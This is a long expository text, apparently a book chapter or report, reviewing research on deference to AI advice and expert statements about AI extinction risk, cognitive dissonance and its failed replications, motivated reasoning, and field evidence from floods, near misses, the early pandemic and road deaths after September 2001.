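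The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better guide. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right, while those with access got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong on half the problems, so people with access averaged about 51%, slightly better than those without. Deferring to it lowered their scores on the problems where it erred, but was not clearly a mistake overall. They should still have checked the answers they could have worked out for themselves. Access also raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, much more than it raised their accuracy.

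In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice rather than more distrustful in general. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, we can't tell which one helped.

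Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline any question, and in one experiment they declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

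In another experiment, access to the AI raised participants' average confidence rating from 29.6 to 75.9 and lowered the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%. In a version that paid 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, participants asked the AI for help somewhat less often and 17% of answers were correct, but they still almost never declined to answer. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

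Sensible delegation could still explain why people followed the AI's advice, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was wrong. Whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what a person can know about it beforehand, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who is 73% sure of an answer should give it if a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. The experiments show that a fluent answer can remove the doubt that would have kept people silent. But to show that this confidence was unreasonable, the researchers would have had to give participants a fair picture of the AI's reliability first.

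It is also unclear whether people defer more to machines than to human experts. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 for advice from a company's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (the one for the company's AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79). The results also depend on the measure, since participants moved on average only 0.41 of the way towards the personal AI's advice and 0.44 of the way towards the human expert's. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when money was at stake.

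### The 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so a reader who wasn't already convinced had little to go on except the signatories' names.

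How much the number of names should count depends on how far the signatories share the same sources of error. Suppose each expert estimates a quantity with error variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of n such estimates has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the average of m independent estimates has σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent experts:

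effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 350 signatories have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 350/175.5, or about 2. It is about 10 at a correlation of 0.1, and 78 at 0.01. Adding names hardly helps once the correlation, r, is substantial, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in the experts' errors comes from causes they all share, such as having read the same papers or trusted the same forecasts, and averaging cancels only the other half.

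The formula applies to numerical estimates from equally accurate experts whose errors are equally correlated between every pair. It also assumes that nobody chose the experts for their answers, but people signed the statement because they agreed with it. r measures the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions, so experts who agree because they have all seen the same good evidence may be right. Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Two independent experts can still be worth hearing if each is well informed.

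People may already treat a crowd of experts roughly this way. Yaniv (2012) describes experiments in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight. This wastes information if the opinions are independent. But if the opinions have a correlation of 0.5, two advisers provide as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and eight provide only as much as 1.8, so ignoring the difference loses little information.

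Deference can also lead people to dismiss the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly rejected the idea that AI threatens human existence. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of the nearly 4,000 researchers it analysed were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said that a survey he had answered encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction because it did not specify how AI would cause it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

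Someone who wants to follow the experts must therefore choose among them. In experiments with several advisers, people mostly relied on opinions close to their own and disregarded distant ones. If they do the same with AI, those who already worry about it will listen to Hinton, those who don't will listen to LeCun, and both groups can say they are deferring to an expert.

Warnings from company heads raise a further problem because the speakers have a stake in how people respond. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares these warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison explains why the warnings alarm people, but an aircraft engineer can check such a figure against test results and crash records, which don't exist for extinction.

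When an AI company's executive warns the public that AI is dangerous, the warning can drive away customers and invite regulation, which makes it more credible. It can also advertise how powerful the company's products are or win support for rules that burden smaller rivals. How far a listener should update depends on how much more likely the executive would be to issue the warning if the danger were large than if it were small. If he would issue it 60% of the time when the danger is large and 30% of the time when it is small, the warning doubles the odds that the danger is large. A listener who had put that probability at 5% should then raise it to about 9.5%.

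## Experiments and archives on cognitive dissonance and motivated reasoning

In 1957 the American social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that tension between what people believe and what they do changes their beliefs. A company head who warns that AI could end humanity but keeps building it may feel this tension, and so may a listener who believes the warning but carries on as before.

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs or actions are inconsistent, especially on matters important to them. They relieve it by changing something, usually whatever is easiest to change. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer can quit, but may find it easier to doubt the research.

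Suppose someone thinks AI may well end humanity but has changed nothing about her life. If she feels a conflict, she can act (for example, by changing jobs or campaigning for regulation), lower her estimate of the danger, or keep the estimate but stop thinking about it. Acting takes the most effort, so dissonance theory predicts that many people will do one of the other two. It doesn't predict which, and a survey of people's probability estimates would detect only the lowered estimates. She may also feel no conflict if she sees nothing useful to do.

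### The one-dollar lie

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

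The control group's average was −0.45, the $20 group's was −0.05 and the $1 group's was +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that the men paid $20 felt little conflict because the money was a good enough reason to lie. The men paid $1 had no such excuse, and they reduced the conflict by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

Each group contained only 20 men, and the two paid groups did not differ significantly on the other three questions, which included whether they would take part in a similar experiment. The researchers also discarded 11 of their 71 participants, some because they refused the job or told the woman the truth. Dropping people who resist can create a false effect, because they may also be the least likely to change their minds.

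### The replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied whether people had a choice, instead of how much they were paid. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some that they could refuse and instructing the others to write. People who could have refused have no excuse for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will move further towards the opinion in the essay. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a very large effect of this kind (d = 2.40) with ten students in each group.

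Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an improved version of the experiment as a registered report. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the students read that a university committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees and had enough arguments against it but needed arguments in favour. The experimenter told one group to begin writing these arguments. Another group was reminded that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and given a form to sign. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other topics that future committees might consider. Everyone had up to five minutes to write and then rated the rise in fees.

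| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for the policy | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Told to argue for the policy | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Free to refuse, wrote on other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The main analysis covered 3,822 students. Freedom to refuse made no difference to their support for the policy (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), although students in the voluntary group felt much freer. Students who freely argued for the policy supported it more than those who wrote on other topics (d = 0.26). The results were much the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had refused or ignored the instructions.

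The lack of any effect of choice is the bigger problem for dissonance theory. Both groups that argued for higher fees did the same work, but only one had the excuse of having little choice. If people change their minds to justify what they have done, the group without that excuse should have changed more. The difference between arguing for the fees and writing about something else has a simpler explanation, which is that someone who spends five minutes looking for good arguments may find some and can be persuaded by them without feeling any discomfort.

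Festinger's original theory put more weight on inconsistency than on choice, and students in both essay groups had acted inconsistently. Sleegers therefore said that the shift tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Both groups also reported more discomfort than the students who wrote on other topics. But among the students who freely argued for the policy, those who felt more discomfort supported it less afterwards. That is hard to explain if discomfort caused the change, though students who changed their minds may then have felt less discomfort or remembered it differently. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings.

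### The critics and the reply

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long worked on the theory, noted that students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups would have changed their minds. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied with freedom ratings from 61 earlier studies. Their students who were told to write did feel freer than usual, but in nine of the earlier studies people told to write felt even freer, and those studies still reported support for the theory. The objection works only if a moderate sense of freedom produces the full effect. If the effect grows steadily with freedom, the two-point gap between the groups' freedom ratings should have produced some difference in how much they changed their minds.

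Pauer and colleagues, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Among students who argued against their own view, only those who felt free moved towards the position they had argued. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and that students who strongly opposed higher fees may have both felt more pressured by the task and been harder to persuade.

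Other critics blamed distractions, such as the pandemic or a short unrelated task before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a brief task can remove the effect, dissonance would rarely matter in ordinary life, where people are almost always doing something else. People who worry about AI but do nothing about it have far more distractions than a student in an experiment.

The earlier experiments are too weak to outweigh the replication. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 experiments that used the essay task and varied how much choice participants had about writing the essay. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and none was preregistered. With groups that small, only an observed effect size (d) of about 0.78 or more is statistically significant, so publication bias alone could have produced the average of 0.81 that an earlier meta-analysis found.

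*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, cites evidence from outside the laboratory. In studies of military conscription, people did not come to justify what they had been forced to do. But the usual version of the theory doesn't predict that they would, because conscripts can attribute their actions to being forced. The commentary's other example, initiation rituals in student fraternities, is a better test because students choose to join. Harsher rituals were not associated with greater solidarity.

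### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous evidence for dissonance outside the laboratory is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Committed members, they wrote, then believed more firmly than before and eagerly sought publicity and converts, though they had previously avoided recruiting.

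Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed research papers and the UFO magazines of the time. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's leading follower, had published the prophecy in a UFO magazine that September. The observers' notes record Martin saying that her job until the flood was to gather recruits.

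The notes also show how much the researchers influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Outside, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith, and Laughead gave a passionate speech about refusing to doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message saying the flood had been called off. Another observer faked messages from aliens for a member of the group.

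Kelly says that the group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. He also cites research finding that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed prophecies.

Kelly's evidence on recruitment and interference is strong because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His evidence that belief collapsed is weaker. He concedes that members kept believing for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Laughead later suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead of their bodies. Kelly counts this as backtracking, but it could equally be the kind of face-saving reinterpretation that Festinger predicted.

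The historian Aaron Gulyas raises a related objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that flaws in the study don't undermine the idea of dissonance. Kelly replies that the book was about belief in a specific prophecy, not belief in aliens. Whoever is right, researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, and one of them helped produce its most important scene. The case can't show how believers behave when left alone, so it is poor evidence that people with a stake in some view of AI will hold it more firmly when events prove them wrong.

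### When a choice reveals a preference

Psychologists have also tested dissonance with a method that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. The standard explanation is that giving up something good is uncomfortable, so people convince themselves that they chose well.

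In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking for two posters is 6 and 4 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 5. When asked to choose, she takes the one she really prefers. If she then rates them accurately, at 6 and 4, the gap has grown from 0 to 2 although she likes each poster as much as before. If she had truly preferred the other poster, she would have chosen it, and the gap would still have grown in favour of her choice. Averaging over many people therefore doesn't remove the error.

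Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some participants give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, even though participants had not yet made a choice to justify. Researchers can correct for the error by subtracting this movement from the movement in people who choose after the first rating and before the second. In 2021 Maya Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that made this correction, and an effect of about d = 0.4 remained. The studies averaged only about 50 people each, so publication bias may have inflated the effect, but they are better evidence for self-justification than the essay experiments now are.

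The same error can mislead anyone who asks whether a job at an AI company changes a person's beliefs. If two engineers give the same estimate of the danger and only one joins a leading laboratory, she may already have been less worried than her answer suggested. A lower estimate from her a year later wouldn't prove that the job changed her mind.

### Rejecting a problem because of its solution

Dissonance is only one possible source of motivated reasoning. People can also want a conclusion to be false because of what it would commit them to. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay used the term "solution aversion" for one form of this, in which people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy.

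In an experiment published in 2014, Americans read the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, together with a remedy based on either government regulation or the free market. When the remedy was regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made little difference to Democrats' answers. Another experiment by the same researchers suggested that people on the left do something similar, since supporters of gun control played down violent burglary when the remedy was looser gun laws.

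This design comes close to a test of self-justification, because it changes only how unwelcome it would be to accept the evidence. But readers can also infer something about the writer from the proposed remedy. A Republican who sees a call for regulation may suspect a partisan source and trust its figures less, which can be reasonable. He may also privately believe that temperatures will rise but deny it to express his opposition to regulation. The large retest of papers from that period confirmed only about half of them, so the size of the difference should be treated with caution.

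If solution aversion applies to AI, people who dislike regulation will doubt the danger more when the proposed remedy is an international ban on advanced systems than when it is more safety research. People who already want to restrain technology companies might find the danger more believable when the proposed remedy is a ban.

### Avoiding information

People can avoid looking at evidence they suspect they won't like. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied this in 2007 with a game in which one player chose between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also determined whether a stranger received $5 or $1, but she didn't know which option was better for the stranger unless she clicked a button. Clicking was free, yet many players took the $6 without clicking.

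In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues pooled data from 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40% avoided learning how their choice would affect someone else, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. Some participants probably skipped the information because they didn't care or weren't paying attention. But others seem to have wanted an excuse to be selfish, since they would have been generous if they had known the consequences.

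Some people also avoid bad news about themselves. Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered students free tests for two types of herpes virus, using blood they had already agreed to give. About 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder type, and about 16% did so for the more feared type. Most students accepted both tests.

Someone who avoids reading about AI risk may keep a low estimate without reasoning badly about anything she has read. This avoidance is hard to detect in experiments where researchers give everyone a description of the danger. It isn't always a mistake. If she can do nothing about extinction, reading about it may keep her awake and help nobody. Avoidance is easier to criticise in a minister or a laboratory head, whose decisions could change if the news were bad.

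### Motivated reasoning or different starting points

Two people can disagree more after reading the same evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students with strong views on the death penalty one study suggesting it deters murder and another suggesting it doesn't. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their view was better, and said their view had grown stronger.

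A widening disagreement can look like motivated reasoning even when there is none. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will escape human control, and Ben thinks there is a 1% chance. Both read a report that would be four times as likely to appear if the danger were real. Each applies Bayes' rule and multiplies their odds by four. Ann's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. Ben's rise from 1:99 to about 1:25, a probability of 3.9%. The gap between them has grown from 19 to 46 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake.

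Ben may also trust the report less than Ann does, and that can be reasonable too. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a bad study, so people should check it more carefully. If someone reported that a coin had landed heads 40 times in a row, most of us would suspect the coin or the reporter before we believed it was luck. To prove motivated reasoning, a researcher must show that people distrust a claim because they dislike it, not because they already found it improbable.

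Michael Thaler, an economist, devised a way to separate the two. He asks people to answer a factual question with the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is higher or lower than theirs, from a source that may be reliable or may always state the opposite of the truth. Since they thought both directions equally likely, they should learn nothing from the message about whether the source is reliable. Thaler found that Americans nevertheless trusted the source more when the message suited their political party, on subjects including climate change, crime and immigration.

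He then used the same method for news that was simply good or bad, on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality. In two experiments with more than 1,500 people, people showed no tendency to trust good news more than bad. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics.

These results suggest that people reason defensively when a conclusion bears on their political identity. They count against the idea that people disbelieve warnings about AI merely because extinction would be terrible. If opinions on AI risk come to divide along party lines, motivated reasoning about it could grow even if the danger became no more frightening.

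### Fear of death

Some people argue that extinction messages fail because death is too frightening to think about. They can cite terror management theory, which proposes that people control their fear of death by defending their culture's view of the world and their own self-esteem. In the usual experiment, researchers ask some people to write about their own death and others about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a short delay, both groups judge someone who supports or attacks their values.

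A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 (d of about 0.75) between reminders of death and such defensive judgements. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, reanalysed the data, corrected for publication bias, and obtained 0.22 (d of about 0.45). They also repeated an experiment in which people reminded of death had given much higher ratings to an essay saying that humans are unlike other animals. The original comparison used 20 people and found d = 1.13, while the replication used 128 students in Barcelona and found d = 0.09.

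A larger project, Many Labs 4, repeated another classic experiment with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories. The original experiment found that Americans reminded of death felt more favourable towards a writer who praised the United States and less favourable towards one who criticised it. Richard Klein and colleagues could not reproduce this, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned and that a different analysis showed an effect.

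Even if the theory were correct, it wouldn't clearly predict that people reject warnings about AI. An engineer who believes in technological progress might defend AI after thinking about death, while someone who thinks humans have grown arrogant might find the warning more convincing. The theory also holds that people push away conscious thoughts of death, for instance by telling themselves that they are healthy. That idea is closer to the popular argument, but the failed replications did not test it, because they measured how people defended their values later.

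In 2015, however, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments with over 27,000 people, mostly on health and safety, and found that messages designed to arouse fear changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of d = 0.29. They identified no circumstances in which such messages backfired, and the messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Most of these experiments concerned dangers with a simple remedy, such as using sunscreen, and AI risk has no such remedy.

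### Predictions for AI risk

None of these experiments measured beliefs about catastrophic AI risk, so their implications for it are untested predictions. The replication of the essay experiment suggests that arguing for a position shifts people's views slightly toward it, whether or not they chose to argue for it. If this holds for AI risk, a company spokesperson who regularly argues that AI is safe should become somewhat more confident that it is, and a campaigner who regularly argues that it is dangerous should become somewhat more worried. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write for one side or the other and asking them before and after how likely they think a catastrophe is.

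If self-justification has its own effect on beliefs, people who write that AI is safe should change their minds more when they were free to refuse than when they had no choice. Present evidence suggests they won't. Surveys that link using AI to lower concern can't show whether self-justification is the cause, because people who worry less may be more willing to use it. A minister who has staked her career on the growth of AI may likewise have been less worried to begin with, even if politicians do become attached to failing programmes.

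It is harder to test whether people distrust warnings because the warnings are unwelcome. Thaler's method requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Researchers could instead ask about checkable facts, such as how often an AI system broke its instructions in a published test. They could then see whether people who work for AI companies, or people who campaign against those companies, put more trust in messages that favor their own side.

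## Field records from disasters, cockpits and hospitals

People in an experiment usually know that nothing terrible will happen to them. Homeowners, pilots and nurses have more to lose, and insurance files and accident reports record some of what they do. Their reasons are usually harder to work out from these records.

### Flood insurance

American home insurance policies exclude floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy separate cover through a federal programme. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the programme's sales records with floods that the president had declared disasters. In the year after a flood, flooded communities had 9% more policies per person than in the year before. The increase then faded, and after nine years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 9% is a share of existing policies, not of homes, so a flood persuaded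 only a small minority of uninsured homeowners to buy.

The price of cover did not rise after a flood, and most communities already had decades of flood records. One more flood should therefore have changed people's estimates very little. Suppose a resident estimates the yearly chance of a flood as a weighted average of past years:

estimate = Σ δ^(t−s) y_s / Σ δ^(t−s)

Here y_s is 1 if year s had a flood and 0 if it didn't, t is the current year, and δ sets how quickly old years lose weight. (Gallagher's version also includes initial beliefs.) At δ = 1, every year counts equally, so a flood in the 51st year of records adds 1/51, or about 2 percentage points, to the estimate, and nine years later it still adds 1/60, or 1.7 points. At δ = 0.8, the same flood adds 20 points at first and only 2.7 points nine years later. Insurance sales followed the second pattern much more closely, and the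 best-fitting versions of Gallagher's model all gave old floods less weight.

The spike and decline could also occur without homeowners forgetting anything, because people move. If people count only the floods that happened while they lived in a place, sales will fall as newcomers replace residents who remember the last one. Gallagher found that the average American rate of moving between counties, 5.5% a year, could produce this pattern. The evidence that it did is mixed. Sales fell back faster in growing communities, as expected if newcomers were responsible, but counties with many newcomers did not have larger jumps after a flood. The sales records also don't show whether a policy lapsed because its owner lost interest or sold the house. And newcomers could have learned about earlier floods, since detailed maps summarise the risk (Gallagher, 2014).

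The effect of television is harder to explain as rational learning. Sales also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The increase did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two places had similar flood histories. These viewers seem to have responded to news of a flood without considering what it implied about their own homes, as people do when they rely on availability.

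These records are better evidence that concern depends on recent events than that people buy too little insurance. The flood insurance Yudkowsky described was heavily subsidised, but Gallagher reports that most homeowners pay 30–40% more than their expected damage, and that owners of older buildings pay roughly what they can expect to lose. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of properties exposed to floods are uninsured, but some of those owners may find the price too high or count on government aid. Recent events have a similar effect on concern in experiments where people learn about rare losses from experience. Smaller AI disasters might raise concern about extinction in the same way, and the concern might fade as quickly.

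### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In their first study, students and NASA staff judged a manager who had taken shortcuts on a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had failed, and others that only luck had saved it. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when it had succeeded, and much lower when it had failed.

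In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and took more risks, though its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Their error seems to have been in how they responded to the risk rather than in how likely they thought failure was.

A near miss can also alarm people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster "that did not occur", and are more careful when they see it as one that almost happened. People differ in which view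 they tend to take. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* developed a ten-item questionnaire with 298 respondents, whose scores helped predict how they reacted to a near miss in a disaster scenario.

Research suggests that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* calls this research "unequivocal", which is too strong, because one small group of researchers did much of the work and their participants were deciding about imaginary storms and spacecraft. The best-known real case is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. But we remember the foam because *Columbia* was lost, so to judge how poorly NASA interpreted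 its near misses, we would also need to know how many other recurring faults it tolerated that never caused an accident.

### Exponential growth in the early pandemic

Experience can also mislead people when a danger is growing quickly. If infections double every three days, they increase 32-fold in 15 days. Someone who expects every three days to add only as many cases as the first three will predict a sixfold rise. This error is an example of exponential growth bias, the tendency to see exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, in one case by asking people about duckweed spreading across a pond.

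*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they were not simply playing down the epidemic.

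In the second study, some participants first read that American cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day. This partly corrected their estimates, and they supported social distancing more than the other participants (p = 0.019). In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Those told to work it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered straight away, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024).

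The third study is more convincing because both groups had the same facts, whereas the message in the second hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. But both effects on support were only just statistically significant, and Lammers and colleagues did not measure whether anyone stayed at home. *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic* also found that few of the people it surveyed understood exponential growth, so there was much to correct. In another experiment, the typical participant judged the benefit of such measures correctly when it was expressed as time gained instead of cases avoided, which suggests an easier way to explain it.

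A forecast can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Reported American cases rose about eightfold in the 15 days from 24 March, as schools and businesses closed, so someone who applied the doubling rule correctly would have predicted about four times too many. Although a straight line underestimates an epidemic while it is accelerating, an exponential curve overestimates it once growth slows. The same applies to forecasts of AI capabilities, and translating those into forecasts of risk is harder still because a system twice as capable is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

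These results are more encouraging than those of Coleman and colleagues, whose lesson in arithmetic did not raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction. In March 2020 the danger was already in the news every day, and people knew what they were being asked to do about it.

### Road deaths after September 2001

Vivid disasters can also make people so cautious about one danger that they expose themselves to another. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suggested that some of them drove instead and died on the road.

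Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, found that Americans flew less and drove more after the September 11 attacks. Air travel in each of the last three months of 2001 was 12–20% lower than a year earlier. Driving on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving, was up 5.2% from a year earlier, compared with a year-on-year increase of about 1% before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded their usual level for 12 months, then returned to it. From the excess, Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 people had died trying to avoid flying, about six times the 256 killed on the four hijacked planes.

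Other researchers using American crash data disagree about the number. They include Sivak and Flannagan (*Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*); Su, Tran and colleagues (*Driving under the influence (of stress)*, 2009); Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (*Driving fatalities after 9/11*, 2009); and Deonandan and Backwell (*Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, 2011).

| Study | Period | Estimated extra road deaths |
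|---|---|---|
| Deonandan and Backwell | 20 days after the attacks | No appreciable change in the death rate |
| Su and colleagues | October–December 2001 | No significant national rise |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October–December 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 | 327 a month |
| Gigerenzer | October 2001–September 2002 | 1,595 |
| Blalock and colleagues | Whole period of the effect | Up to 2,300 |

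Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies estimated the number of deaths to expect without the attacks. Gigerenzer compared each month with the average for 1996–2000, plus a small adjustment, which gives an excess of about 336 deaths for October to December. Sivak and Flannagan projected the trend from the months before the attacks and got three times as many. Estimates can also change as researchers refine their models. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported a figure of 1,200 from an earlier version of the work by Blalock and colleagues. Su and colleagues found no national rise, but their test of miles driven used only nine monthly figures and could easily have missed a real increase.

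It is also unclear how many of the extra deaths resulted from people driving instead of flying. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), 45% of the excess deaths Sivak and Flannagan found were on local roads, and a disproportionate share were pedestrians and cyclists. On rural interstates, where people who had switched from flying should have been driving, deaths rose by only 1% more than expected. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents involving drink or drugs, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Some travellers may also have avoided airports because of the new security checks. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise.

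Whether people who switched to driving made a mistake depends on what they could have known. Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as a nonstop flight. By that calculation, a 600-mile drive is about 50 times as dangerous as the flight, so driving was safer only if the threat of further attacks had made flying more than 50 times as dangerous as usual. That seems unlikely in hindsight, but in October 2001 nobody knew how many more hijackers there were. A vivid AI accident could similarly lead people to avoid the product involved without making them any safer from AI in general.

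### A telephone order in a hospital

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a test of obedience in nurses who did not know they were being studied. A man calling himself a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The drug was a harmless fake, and its label gave a maximum dose of 10 milligrams. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were prepared to give the dose, but an observer stopped them before any patient received it.

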